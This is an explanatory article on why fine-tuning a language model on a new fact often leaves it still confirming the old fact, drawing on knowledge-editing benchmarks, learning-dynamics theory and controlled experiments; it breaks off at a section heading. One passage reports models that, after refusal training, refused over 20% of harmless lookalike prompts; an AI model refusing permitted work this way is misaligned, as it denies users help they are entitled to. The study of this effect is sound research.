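# Why fine-tuning a language model on a new fact does not remove the old fact it contradicts

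## Background: how a language model holds a fact and how a fact is replaced

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers use it, among other things, to bring a model up to date. For example, when a company gets a new chief executive, developers can train the model on sentences that name her. The model then usually gives her name when asked who runs the company, but it may still confirm her predecessor's name when a user asks whether that is correct. Davidson, Surina and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Future of Facts* that this happens because no sentence in the training data marks the old answer as wrong, and fine-tuned models often fail to draw conclusions that their training text leaves unstated.

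### Prediction, loss and weights

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A fact the model has learned appears as a likely continuation. For example, GPT reliably continues "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*).

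As De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) point out in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, a neural network holds facts implicitly in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, while a conventional database stores them explicitly. A language model therefore has no table where someone could find the Space Needle and change the entry. What a person would count as one fact may also be stored in the model as more than one. With the editing method of Meng and colleagues, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

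The weights get their values from training. An algorithm runs the model over real text and scores each prediction by the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a target text $y$ that follows a context $x$, the loss adds up over the tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to lower the total. Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning both work this way and differ mostly in scale. Davidson and colleagues used a training set of 1,500 sentences to fine-tune models that had been pretrained on between 4 and 36 trillion tokens.

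Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces low-rank adaptation, an alternative that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, so training changes about 262,000 numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first, and subtracting $BA$ after training restores the original model and its old answers. In that sense, LoRA leaves the old answer in the frozen weights and has to outweigh it. Full fine-tuning doesn't keep the old weights separate from the changes, but it also starts from those weights and normally moves them in small steps.

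### One fact, two kinds of question

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer (most papers call the answer the "object"). Replacing a fact means changing the answer while keeping the subject and relation. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes one such change as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson → Rishi Sunak).

Nobody can say how often a real fact appeared in pretraining, so Davidson and colleagues invented facts for their tests. One is that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. This fact can be written as a triple with the answer last: (Blue Striped Axzazari, cure, Hoibalbali). The researchers trained models on ten rewordings of each fact, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and on nothing else about it. This is called paraphrase training, and they did it with full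 fine-tuning.

Suppose the cure changes and the new answer is Drelmavine, a name made up for this example. A tester can check the model in two ways.

The first is a recall question: "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" To answer correctly, the model must produce the name "Drelmavine". It has to pick each token of the name in order from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, and one wrong token makes the answer wrong.

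The other is a verification question, which supplies a name in the prompt and asks whether it is correct: "Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" The model answers with a single word, which is "True" or "False" in the prompts that Davidson and colleagues wrote.

The two questions concern the same fact but require different output tokens, so a model can be good at one and bad at the other. The separation is slightly less strict in practice, because the models in these experiments wrote out some reasoning before the verdict, and a name that appears in the reasoning can affect the verdict.

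Verification also needs more careful scoring. A model that replies "True" to everything would confirm every correct answer, so the tester has to propose wrong answers as well and weight both kinds equally, which gives such a model a score of 50%. Davidson and colleagues did this, and also asked a second version of each question, whether the answer was *incorrect*, to catch models that tend to agree.

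### What a good update should achieve

After a good update, the model gives the new answer however the user words the question. It answers no when asked whether the old answer is true now. If the old answer was once true, the model still gives it when asked about that time. For the British example, with April 2023 as the present, the replies should change as follows.

| Question | Before the update | After a good update |
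|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK's head of government? | Boris Johnson | Rishi Sunak |
| Is Rishi Sunak the UK's head of government? | No | Yes |
| Is Boris Johnson the UK's head of government? | Yes | No |
| Was Boris Johnson the UK's head of government in April 2021? | Yes | Yes |

The last row does not apply to updates that correct an error. De Cao and colleagues show a model that named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia until they changed the answer to Windhoek. The first answer was never true, so there is no reason to keep it. Where the world itself has changed, the last two rows can conflict. A crude way to stop a model from confirming Johnson is to make "Johnson" unlikely wherever British government comes up, but that would damage the history too. Some tests check for this damage. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized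 Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, use AToKe, a dataset built from chains of successive facts such as the chief executives of Amazon, to measure how much earlier information survives when later facts are added.

The third row assumes that the relation allows only one answer at a time. "Head of government" is exclusive in this sense, because Johnson no longer holds the office once Sunak does. Many relations are not exclusive. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) uses a sentence about Steve Jobs that gives businessman, inventor and industrial designer as correct answers for his occupation. These answers do not contradict each other, so teaching a model that Jobs was an inventor does not require removing the fact that he was a businessman.

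A disease can have two cures, just as a person can have two occupations, and the training sentence "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali" leaves room for another. A model that then learns about Drelmavine and accepts both names has not obviously contradicted itself, although the wording "the cure" in the test question suggests there is only one. But a model that accepts both Johnson and Sunak as the current head of government has made a mistake. Davidson and colleagues call a model that accepts both the old and the new answer "multi-verse", and whether that state is an error depends on the relation.

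Even with an exclusive relation, the new fact alone does not imply that the old one is false. A sentence stating that Sunak heads the government does not mention Johnson. To infer that Johnson no longer does, the model must also use the rule that a country has one head of government at a time. This is an example of latent generalisation, the use of information that training text implies but does not state.

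### Knowledge editing and its measures

Much of the evidence on replaced facts comes from work on knowledge editing, which aims to change chosen facts in a trained model without changing the rest of its behaviour. In an early formal definition, De Cao and colleagues take an input $x$, the model's current answer $y$ and a desired answer $a$, and look for new weights that change the answer to $x$ from $y$ to $a$ without changing predictions on unaffected inputs. Fine-tuning is one way to find such weights. Other methods calculate a change to a few selected weights, or train a second network to predict the change.

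The field mostly relies on three measures, under a confusing variety of names.

| Measure | What the tester checks | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the trained prompt | The model gives the new answer to the wording used in the edit | Reliability, efficacy, edit success |
| Generality | It also gives the new answer to rewordings | Generalization, paraphrase score, equivalence accuracy |
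| Specificity | Its answers on other matters have not changed | Locality, neighbourhood score, retain accuracy |

Success on the trained prompt is now almost useless for comparing methods, because Nguyen and colleagues found it at 97 to 98% for every method they tried. They compared the methods on generality instead. Specificity depends heavily on which "other matters" the tester picks. Meng and colleagues tested subjects close to the edited one. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field of work to medicine, some methods also made the model describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a medical scientist. Nguyen and colleagues measure specificity more broadly, by the score on a general exam called MMLU.

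Whether an edit counts as successful also depends on the scoring rule. For their own dataset, Meng and colleagues count an edit as a success if the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one as a continuation of the prompt. A model that gives the new answer, "Drelmavine", a probability of 0.31 and the old answer, "Hoibalbali", 0.30 would pass. They also report the average size of the difference, but the headline score does not depend on it.

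Stricter scoring greatly lowered the reported success of editing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) objected mainly to two testing practices. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct beginning of the answer before asking for each further token. A model that would have started on "Hoibalbali" loses credit for the first token, but is then given the start of "Drelmavine" and only has to continue it. The other is cutting the output off at the length of the expected answer, which would hide the error if a model wrote "Drelmavine" and then added "or Hoibalbali". When Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and had another language model judge the results, six methods averaged 38.5% success on one Llama 2 model, against about 96% under the usual rules. Newer work has started to use free generation as a core measure, as in *Generalizable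 Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026).

Three benchmarks recur throughout this literature:

- CounterFact, from Meng and colleagues, has 21,919 records, each of which replaces a true statement with a false one and comes with rewordings and prompts about neighbouring subjects.
- ZsRE consists of questions and answers that editing researchers adapted from the reading-comprehension data of Levy and colleagues, typically with one rewording and one unrelated fact per record.
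- MQuAKE, from Zhong and colleagues, asks questions whose answers follow from a chain of two to four facts, such as who is married to the British prime minister, after an edit to one or more links, with 9,218 cases built on invented changes and 1,868 on real ones between April 2021 and April 2023.

Some edits in these collections involve relations that aren't exclusive. Curie, for example, could have worked in both physics and medicine. The form of the prompt also matters. ZsRE presents its facts as questions, and CounterFact presents them as sentences to complete. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when the prompt was a sentence to complete, models failed 70% of the time to recall facts that had been successfully edited in the ZsRE form. A model could answer 1904 when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth but fail to supply it after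 "Martha Neumark was born on".

None of the three measures covers a verification question about the old answer, such as "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" This question is not a rewording of the recall question, because it calls for a different output, and it is not an unrelated question whose answer should stay the same. Davidson and colleagues note that evaluations of editing have tested almost only recall. De Cao and colleagues did edit a model that judges whether statements are true, but they tested recall on a different model, so we cannot tell from their results whether a single model gives the new answer while still confirming the old one.

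## Theory: what training on the new answer does to the old one

Training on sentences that state only the new answer acts directly against the old answer at just one point, where the model has to produce the name. At every other prompt, including the verification question, the effect on the old answer depends on how far the change at that point carries over. The direct effect can be worked out almost entirely by arithmetic, but the carry-over also has to be measured because it depends on how the model represents the two prompts.

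### The push at the trained prompt

For each position in a text, a model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Take the training sentence "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Drelmavine", and suppose for now that each drug name is a single token. The loss at that token is

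$$L = -\log p_{\text{new}} = -z_{\text{new}} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the new answer and 0 for every other token. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. Training moves the logits the opposite way, so the new answer's logit rises in proportion to $1 - p_{\text{new}}$, and every other token's logit falls in proportion to that token's own probability. The old answer, "Hoibalbali", appears nowhere in the sentence. It gets a push only because probabilities have to sum to one, which puts its logit in the sum inside the loss.

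A small example shows how strong this push is and how it fades. There are three candidates: the old answer with a logit of 4, and the new answer and an unrelated one with logits of 0. Each step subtracts $2(p_i - y_i)$ from each logit. (Real training changes weights, and the logits follow. But Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that a model takes exactly this kind of step if only its last layer is trainable.)

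| Steps taken | Logits (old, new, unrelated) | Probabilities (old, new, unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.07, 1.96, −0.04 | 0.49, 0.45, 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.08, 3.07, −0.16 | 0.12, 0.85, 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.85, 3.37, −0.22 | 0.07, 0.90, 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.29, 4.15, −0.45 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 |

The first step lowers the old answer's logit by 1.93 and the third by only 0.23, because the decrease is proportional to the old answer's probability, which has fallen sharply by then. The logit keeps falling, but very slowly. After a hundred steps it is about −0.6, while the unrelated answer's is about −1.0. At this step size, the gap between the two shrinks at every step but never closes, so the old answer remains the second most probable however long training continues. Ordinary fine-tuning can leave the old answer fairly probable in real models too.

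Beyond this example, a logit step of this form always lowers the odds of the old answer against the new one, whatever the step's size. It also lowers the old answer's probability if either the old or the new answer is currently the most likely token.

That condition can fail. "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is" might well continue with "still", as in "still unknown". Suppose "still" has a probability of 0.78, the old answer 0.20 and the new answer 0.02. One step of size 1 raises the new answer to 0.09, but it also raises the old answer to 0.29. The step lowers the score of "still" the most, and the old answer picks up part of the probability that "still" loses. So the new answer can take probability from other continuations, and a falling training loss doesn't prove that the old answer has become less likely.

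Real names also take several tokens. If the old name begins with "Hoi" and the new one with "Drel", the two compete only at that first token. No training sentence contains "Hoi", so nothing directly lowers the probability that "balbali" follows it. A prompt that supplies the start of the old name therefore skips the only token where training directly lowered that name's probability. A verification question skips it too, because it supplies the whole name.

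### From the trained sentence to another prompt

To follow the effect to a different prompt, let $x_u$ be the text the model trains on and $x_o$ the prompt at which a tester observes it. For one small step of training, Ren and Sutherland derive

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) = -\eta \, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the last term is an error that becomes negligible when the step is small. The formula follows from the chain rule. Errors at the trained text change the weights, the new weights change the logits at the other prompt, and the softmax converts those changes into changes in probability.

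$G$ is the gradient from above, the predicted probability minus the target, with one number per token. It is large when the model is far from predicting the training text and shrinks toward zero as the model learns it.

$K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how far the logit of token $i$ moves at the observed prompt when training pushes on the logit of token $j$ at the trained prompt. Each entry is the dot product of the two logits' gradients with respect to the weights, so it is near zero when the logits depend on different weights, or on the same weights in unrelated directions.

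$A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities, from each token's logit change, so raising every logit by the same amount changes no probabilities.

In his thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) compares this to analyzing forces in mechanics. The force comes from $G$, and $K$ and $A$ shape it before it acts on the prediction in question.

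Even the recall question needs this formula, because paraphrase training contains only statements and never the prompt "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" The sum-to-one argument guarantees that the old answer's odds fall after "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is", but whether they fall after the question depends on $K$. The question is still an easy case, since the same two names are the rival answers to both prompts.

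### Why "yes" can stay at 0.95

Now take the verification question about the old answer, "Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?", and suppose that before the update the model answers "yes" with probability 0.95 and "no" with 0.05. With only two possible words, $A$ reduces to simple arithmetic:

$$\Delta \log P(\text{yes}) \approx 0.05 \times (\Delta z_{\text{yes}} - \Delta z_{\text{no}})$$

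Neither "yes" nor "no" is ever a target in the new training sentences, so their logits can change only through weights that the trained prompt and the yes/no question share. With $K$ near zero, both logits barely change, and the probability of "yes" stays at about 0.95 however far "Hoibalbali" has fallen at the trained prompt. Because probabilities sum to one only within a single prompt, and the questions about Hoibalbali and Drelmavine are separate prompts, a higher "yes" for Drelmavine does not force a lower "yes" for Hoibalbali.

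There is some reason to expect training on the new answer to affect the yes-or-no verdict only weakly. In the simplified model where only the last layer trains, $K$ is the identity matrix multiplied by a single number, which measures how much the features of the two prompts overlap. Each token's logit at the observed prompt then moves only in proportion to its own error at the trained prompt. This is enough to raise the new drug name's logit and lower the old one's at the recall question, because both names had large errors in training. But "yes" and "no" had almost no error. If "yes" had a probability of one in 100,000 after "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is", three steps of size 2 would typically move its logit by less than 0.0001. Any sizeable effect on the verdict has to come from changes in earlier layers.

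Full fine-tuning does change those layers, so it will usually have some effect on the choice between "yes" and "no". The logits of "yes" and "no" start 2.94 apart, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. In the worked example, three steps lowered the old answer's logit by 3.15. If a tenth of that fall carried over to the gap between "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" would drop to 0.93, and if half carried over, it would drop to 0.80. More than nine-tenths would have to carry over to bring "yes" down to even odds.

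A serious objection is that $K$ cannot be near zero in every case. The models of Davidson and colleagues learned from statements alone to confirm their first answers, and later the replacements. Anyone who attributes the multi-verse state to a weak connection therefore has to explain why training on statements teaches a model to accept the new answer but not to reject the old one.

One plausible answer is that the update changes how the model writes the old name without directly correcting how it reads it. When the model first learns the fact, "Hoibalbali" is in the training text, so training adjusts what the model computes when it reads that name next to the disease. The update text contains "Drelmavine" but never "Hoibalbali". Training on it lowers the old name's probability as an output, but doesn't directly correct what the model computes when it reads the name in a verification question.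 (The separation is less clean in models that use one table of numbers for both reading and writing tokens.) This explanation fits the results, but it is a hypothesis about how models represent facts and does not follow from the loss. A direct test would measure $K$ between a statement of the new fact and a verification question about the old one. Ren and Sutherland studied a fairly different case, influence between replies in dialogue.

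If a model reasons before its verdict and writes "the cure is Drelmavine", the new answer is then in its context, and the model could reject the old one by in-context learning even if $K$ contributes nothing. The single-token formula doesn't account for this, because it gives the change in the verdict only for a fixed piece of preceding text.

The reverse question, "What does Hoibalbali cure?", gives a similar result. Suppose the model answers "Blue Striped Axzazari" with probability 0.95. No update sentence contains "Hoibalbali", so none trains the model to name another disease after it, and with $K$ near zero the probability stays at 0.95. Any effect that does carry over may strengthen the old link. A rewording such as "Drelmavine cures Blue Striped Axzazari" trains the model to name that disease after a drug, and if the model treats the two drugs as similar, the disease also becomes more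 likely after "Hoibalbali". A weak connection between the two directions of a fact would be consistent with the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A".

### When the effects do spread

Training on one answer can also make similar answers more likely, at least at first. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred replies, and every 25 updates they measured the probability of other replies that the models never trained on. Rewordings of the preferred reply and the rejected reply to the same prompt both became slightly more likely, then less likely. They explain this by two opposing effects. Learning a reply raises the probability of replies the model treats as similar, by an amount that depends on $K$, but it also lowers the probability of everything else because probabilities must sum to one.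 As the model learns the target, $G$ shrinks and the first effect weakens until the second outweighs it.

An old answer that resembles the new one could therefore become slightly more likely early in an update, and if a developer stops training early, it might still be more likely than it was before. The resemblance in these experiments was rather loose, however. Even an unrelated English sentence became more likely for a while, whereas random strings of words became less likely from the start. Much of the shared increase may come from the sentences being ordinary English prose, which matters less when the answers are short names.

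Rejection can also spread to similar prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse harmful prompts, but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". The researchers applied the same influence formula to the first token of the reply and estimated the overall size of $K$ between prompts. It was high between the harmful prompts and the harmless lookalikes, and stayed fairly stable throughout training. When they first trained an intermediate layer to separate the two kinds of prompt, the models refused fewer of the harmless ones.

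So $K$ is sometimes far from zero, and the spillover depends on it roughly as the theory predicts. But the training data in this case contained refusals, so the result shows that training on "no" answers makes the model more likely to answer "no" to similar prompts. Paraphrase training on a new fact contains no such answers. The size of $K$ also doesn't determine the direction of the effect. Even when two prompts are strongly connected, "yes" and "no" can both become more likely without changing the verdict.

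How far a fact carries over also depends on the training text. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on a repeated statement with training on varied examples (restatements, question-and-answer pairs and other implications of the same fact). After training on the repeated statement, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because they often gave approximately the right answer but not the exact one. Varied examples cut this difference to 3 or 4 points, across two model sizes and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The differences appeared in questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. This is evidence that developers can make a fact more usable by choosing varied training data. It does not show whether such data also removes an old fact, since varied examples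 of the new fact may still contain nothing about the old one.

### Pushing the old answer down directly

If the old answer persists because no training signal acts against it, an obvious remedy is to add one. The simplest way is to reverse the sign of the training step on the old answer. This lowers the old answer's logit in proportion to $1 - p_{\text{old}}$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. The other tokens that were already likely therefore gain the most.

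Suppose the old answer has a probability of 0.60, another wrong name 0.30 and the new answer 0.10. Three training steps of size 1 against the old answer lower its probability to 0.07. The new answer ends where it began, at 0.10, while the other wrong name rises to 0.83 and becomes the model's most likely answer.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a model where only the last layer trains, they prove that the rejected token loses probability and the most likely of the remaining tokens gains it. The effect on the other tokens depends on the starting probabilities. In a test with 50 possible outputs, pushing down the most likely one moved its probability to the next few. Pushing down an output that was already at about 0.00001 raised the most likely output and lowered nearly all the others, including fairly likely ones. The rejected output had little probability to lose,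 so the step mostly sharpened the model's existing preference.

The same thing happened in language models trained with DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. After eight epochs (passes through the training data), the preferred responses, the rejected ones and all the rewordings had become less likely. The probability had moved to the token the model already ranked first at each position, and the total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63.

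For a replaced fact, the risk of squeezing depends on where the two answers diverge. At the first token where "Hoibalbali" and "Drelmavine" differ, the preferred and rejected responses have the same preceding text, so the probability terms in the DPO gradient cancel. The remaining gradient raises the new token's logit, lowers the old token's logit by the same amount, and leaves all other logits unchanged. Squeezing can arise at later tokens, where the preceding texts differ. The choice of training prompt also matters. When training lowers the probability of "yes" on the verification question, the probability moves to "no", the only likely alternative. When training lowers the probability of the old name on a recall question, the probability moves to whichever name ranks next, so it would help to teach the new answer first.

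Two studies found ways to limit the damage, though neither tried to replace a fact. Ren and Sutherland first trained on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that DPO would not be lowering the probability of a response that was already improbable. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's replies to those of a model trained the standard way in 69% of comparisons, and Claude preferred them in 60%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, instead train less strongly against the rejected response as it becomes less likely, and report better captions from a model that describes images.

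### What rational revision would require

A person who learns that Sunak is prime minister stops believing that Johnson is. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) compares the effect of training with philosophical theories of how beliefs should change. The classical theory, AGM, deals with beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't. When new information contradicts old beliefs, the person must give up some of them, and should choose those that explain and inform the least. Bayesian theories deal with degrees of belief and require that they obey the laws of probability. Being prime minister is an exclusive relation, so if the probability that Sunak holds the office is 0.95, the probability that Johnson holds it can be at most 0.05, however the question is phrased.

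Hase and colleagues built an idealised Bayesian agent that starts with a count of one for every possible answer and adds one each time a sentence states that answer. Suppose there are three possible answers and the agent has seen the old one stated 20 times. Its probability for the old answer is 21/23, or 0.91. To believe the new answer at 0.95, the agent must count the new statement as 417 sightings, and the old answer then drops to 21/440, about 0.05. The old answer is still the runner-up, so ranking it second is not in itself irrational. But the agent answers the verification question from the same counts, so its probability of "yes" for the old answer also drops to 0.05, whereas a language model has no shared count that it must use for both questions.

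The researchers trained a small model with 83 million parameters on 204 million tokens of artificial text based on Wikidata. The text included sentences of the form "… is true" and "… is false", and some facts made others more likely. For example, a person's place of education made certain occupations more likely. The researchers then edited single facts with rank-1 LoRA and compared the model with the Bayesian agent to see how far it fell short.

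The model was right every time on the edited sentence, but its accuracy on related questions whose answers should have changed dropped from 97% to 1%. One edit changed where a woman named Grace Stone Coates had studied. The model gave the new university but, unlike the agent, didn't change her most likely occupation to politician. It also didn't come to accept the statement that she had studied there when the statement was followed by "is true".

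That last result differs from the multi-verse state, in which the model does accept the new answer. In terms of the influence formula, training on the edited sentence had almost no influence on the verdict, for the new answer or any other. But the test is weak evidence about larger models. Even before any edit, the small model's probabilities for "is true" sentences were very inconsistent with those for the plain statements, and it seems never to have learned what the phrase means. Hase and colleagues expect that a larger model might do better.

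Their theoretical argument does not depend on the size of the model. They question why a few gradient steps that make "Cowboy Carter" a likely continuation of "Beyoncé's last studio album is" should amount to a rational change of belief. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and later training for truthful replies uses a fixed set of human judgements. Neither requires the model to revise its beliefs as the world changes, so the model may not have learned a habit of revision that fine-tuning could trigger.

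The paper also reports evidence on the other side. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models being fine-tuned sometimes rely more on text that has proved useful for predicting later text. Pretraining or fine-tuning can thus teach a model to weigh its sources, and might also teach it to discard what a better source contradicts. But trusting one source over another is a different skill from rejecting an old answer that the new text never mentions. Pinter and Elhadad had earlier concluded from the shortcomings of editing that developers should not treat language models as editable stores of knowledge, and should look to alternatives such as updating the documents that a model retrieves. Hase and colleagues disagree, arguing that models will need to learn new facts and that people will need to control what models learn.

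A model may also not have a single set of beliefs to revise. In one view discussed by Hase and colleagues, a language model imitates the many people who wrote its training text, and beliefs belong only to the writer it is imitating. A model that confirms both Johnson and Sunak as prime minister might then be imitating one writer from 2021 and another from 2023, each of them consistent. Training for truthful answers pushes models towards a single view of the world, but nobody knows how far. The usual training sentence for a new fact also has no date or source, so even an ideal reasoner could not tell from it whether the old answer had expired, had always been wrong, or was still right and the new sentence false.

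## Controlled experiments that replace one fact with another

Davidson and colleagues seem to be the only researchers so far who have taught a model one fact, replaced it with another, and then asked the model verification questions about both answers.

### Teaching 150 facts and then changing them

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias), with ten training sentences per fact. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then made sure that no invented name appeared in more than one fact, since a repeated name could have accidentally introduced contradictions into the training data. The researchers fine-tuned eight instruction-tuned models: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion).

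The researchers trained each model until it could both recall and verify the facts, or until it reached a maximum number of epochs. To update the facts, they replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training on only the rewritten sentences, so the old answer never appeared again.

When asked to recall the fact, the models gave the new answer and practically stopped giving the old one, as intended. On verification questions, they accepted the new answer but also kept accepting the old one, even though they reasoned before the verdict. Either the new answer didn't come up in the reasoning, or it did and the models didn't treat it as ruling out the old one. Davidson and colleagues do not analyse the reasoning, so it is unclear which happened.

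It is also unclear how common the multi-verse state was. The researchers write that an update "may" leave a model in this state, but they present the update result as a graph without percentages, so readers can't rank the models or estimate how many of the 150 facts ended up with two accepted answers. The code is public, and the researchers say reproducing all the main results takes about 1,000 GPU-hours, so another group could get the numbers with fairly little compute, though nobody seems to have done so yet.

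Unusually, Davidson and colleagues put every training sentence in the user's turn of a chat and left the assistant's turn unused, because the alternatives they tried worked badly. The models therefore learned both answers as things a user might write, but answered the test questions in the assistant's role. The researchers did not test whether the old answer survives equally well when models learn the facts from ordinary documents.

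Recall may switch less completely when the old fact is real. After Nguyen and colleagues used LoRA to update a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters, the model still gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded questions from CounterFact, 6.8% from ZsRE and 3.6% from MQuAKE. After a series of updates, a similar measure was 17.1% for the same model and 11.5% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Pretraining text presumably states most real facts in far more than ten sentences, which would make them harder to displace. But the difference could also come from the training method, since Davidson and colleagues used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

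### Why an old "yes" could outlast the old answer

Two other results from the same study suggest that answering "yes" is generally easier to learn and harder to lose than producing a name. While first learning the facts, all eight models could verify an answer before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more training, and faster in larger models, but it never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. The gap could not be seen in the training loss, which could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed.

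The researchers also took models that had learned the facts and trained them further on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. Recall collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer.

Recall falls further than verification partly because a name takes several tokens and a "yes" takes only one. Suppose unrelated training lowers the probability of each correct token from 0.95 to 0.60. A model that samples its tokens would then write a four-token name correctly only 13% of the time, down from 81%, but would still answer "yes" 60% of the time. The scoring exaggerates the difference further, because guessing earns 50% on verification and almost nothing on recall. Davidson and colleagues call the level where verification settled "non-trivial" without giving a figure, so it is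 hard to tell how much the model still knew.

A fact can also leave a substantial trace after recall has failed. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen 3 model twenty invented facts one after another. When each fact came as a repeated statement, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. Across 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating the fact kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. This is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' finding that the loss on the original sentences rose as recall collapsed, if losing about a third of the gain is enough to break recall.

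These results weaken the case that the multi-verse state has much to do with contradiction. Even when the new training data were unrelated sentences, which offered no rival answer, the model kept answering "yes" to the old fact for longer than it could recall the fact. The old "yes" may survive an update simply because the new training data barely affect it, as with most other things the model learned earlier.

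Davidson and colleagues could check this with models they already have by comparing how fast the old "yes" declines during an update with how fast it declines during the same amount of unrelated training. For five of the eight models, both kinds of training used the same batch size and peak learning rate, although the unrelated training lowered the rate over time and the update kept it constant. If the two declines matched, learning the new answer would affect the verdict about the old one no more than unrelated training does. A faster decline during the update would mean that some of the correction carries over to that verdict, but not enough.

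### Is the missing invalidation the cause?

Davidson and colleagues attribute the multi-verse state to training data that never explicitly marks the old answer as wrong. They inferred this cause without testing it, since they trained no comparison group on data that did.

The learning rate could also have contributed. The researchers halved it for the update because lower rates preserved the models' answers to control questions about real drugs and diseases, but the lower rate might also have preserved the old "yes". The rule for ending training doesn't seem to have guarded against this, since it depended on whether the models had learned the facts they were training on, not on whether they had come to reject the old ones. Longer or more forceful training on the same sentences might have weakened the old "yes" without any invalidation.

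A proper test would need three groups of models, all trained on the new answer. The first group would be trained on nothing else. The second would also be trained on sentences such as "Hoibalbali does not cure Blue Striped Axzazari". The third would instead get the same number of sentences denying that some other drug cures the disease. Without the third group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the second had learned that Hoibalbali is the wrong answer or had only become more likely to answer "False" to anything about this disease.

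Developers can produce such data automatically. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes a prompt for a language model to write a news article in which the new answer replaces the old one for a plausible invented reason. It also describes a prompt for a judge model to check that the article presents the old answer as incorrect or outdated. These articles would change too much at once for an experiment on causes, though, because they add a story and a reason as well as a denial.

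The training data of O'Neill and colleagues come closer to a usable comparison. Their invented facts mostly conflict with common knowledge (one is about a metal that melts when cooled), and their varied examples include some that contrast the new fact with the belief it contradicts. Models trained on these examples used the new facts much more flexibly. But when the researchers trained on 24 varied recall and paraphrase prompts instead, the gap between lenient and strict marking shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points, almost as much as with the full set. So the contrasts seem to have added little to how well the models used the new fact. O'Neill and colleagues did not examine whether the contrasts made the models reject the old belief.

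### When accepting both answers is a mistake

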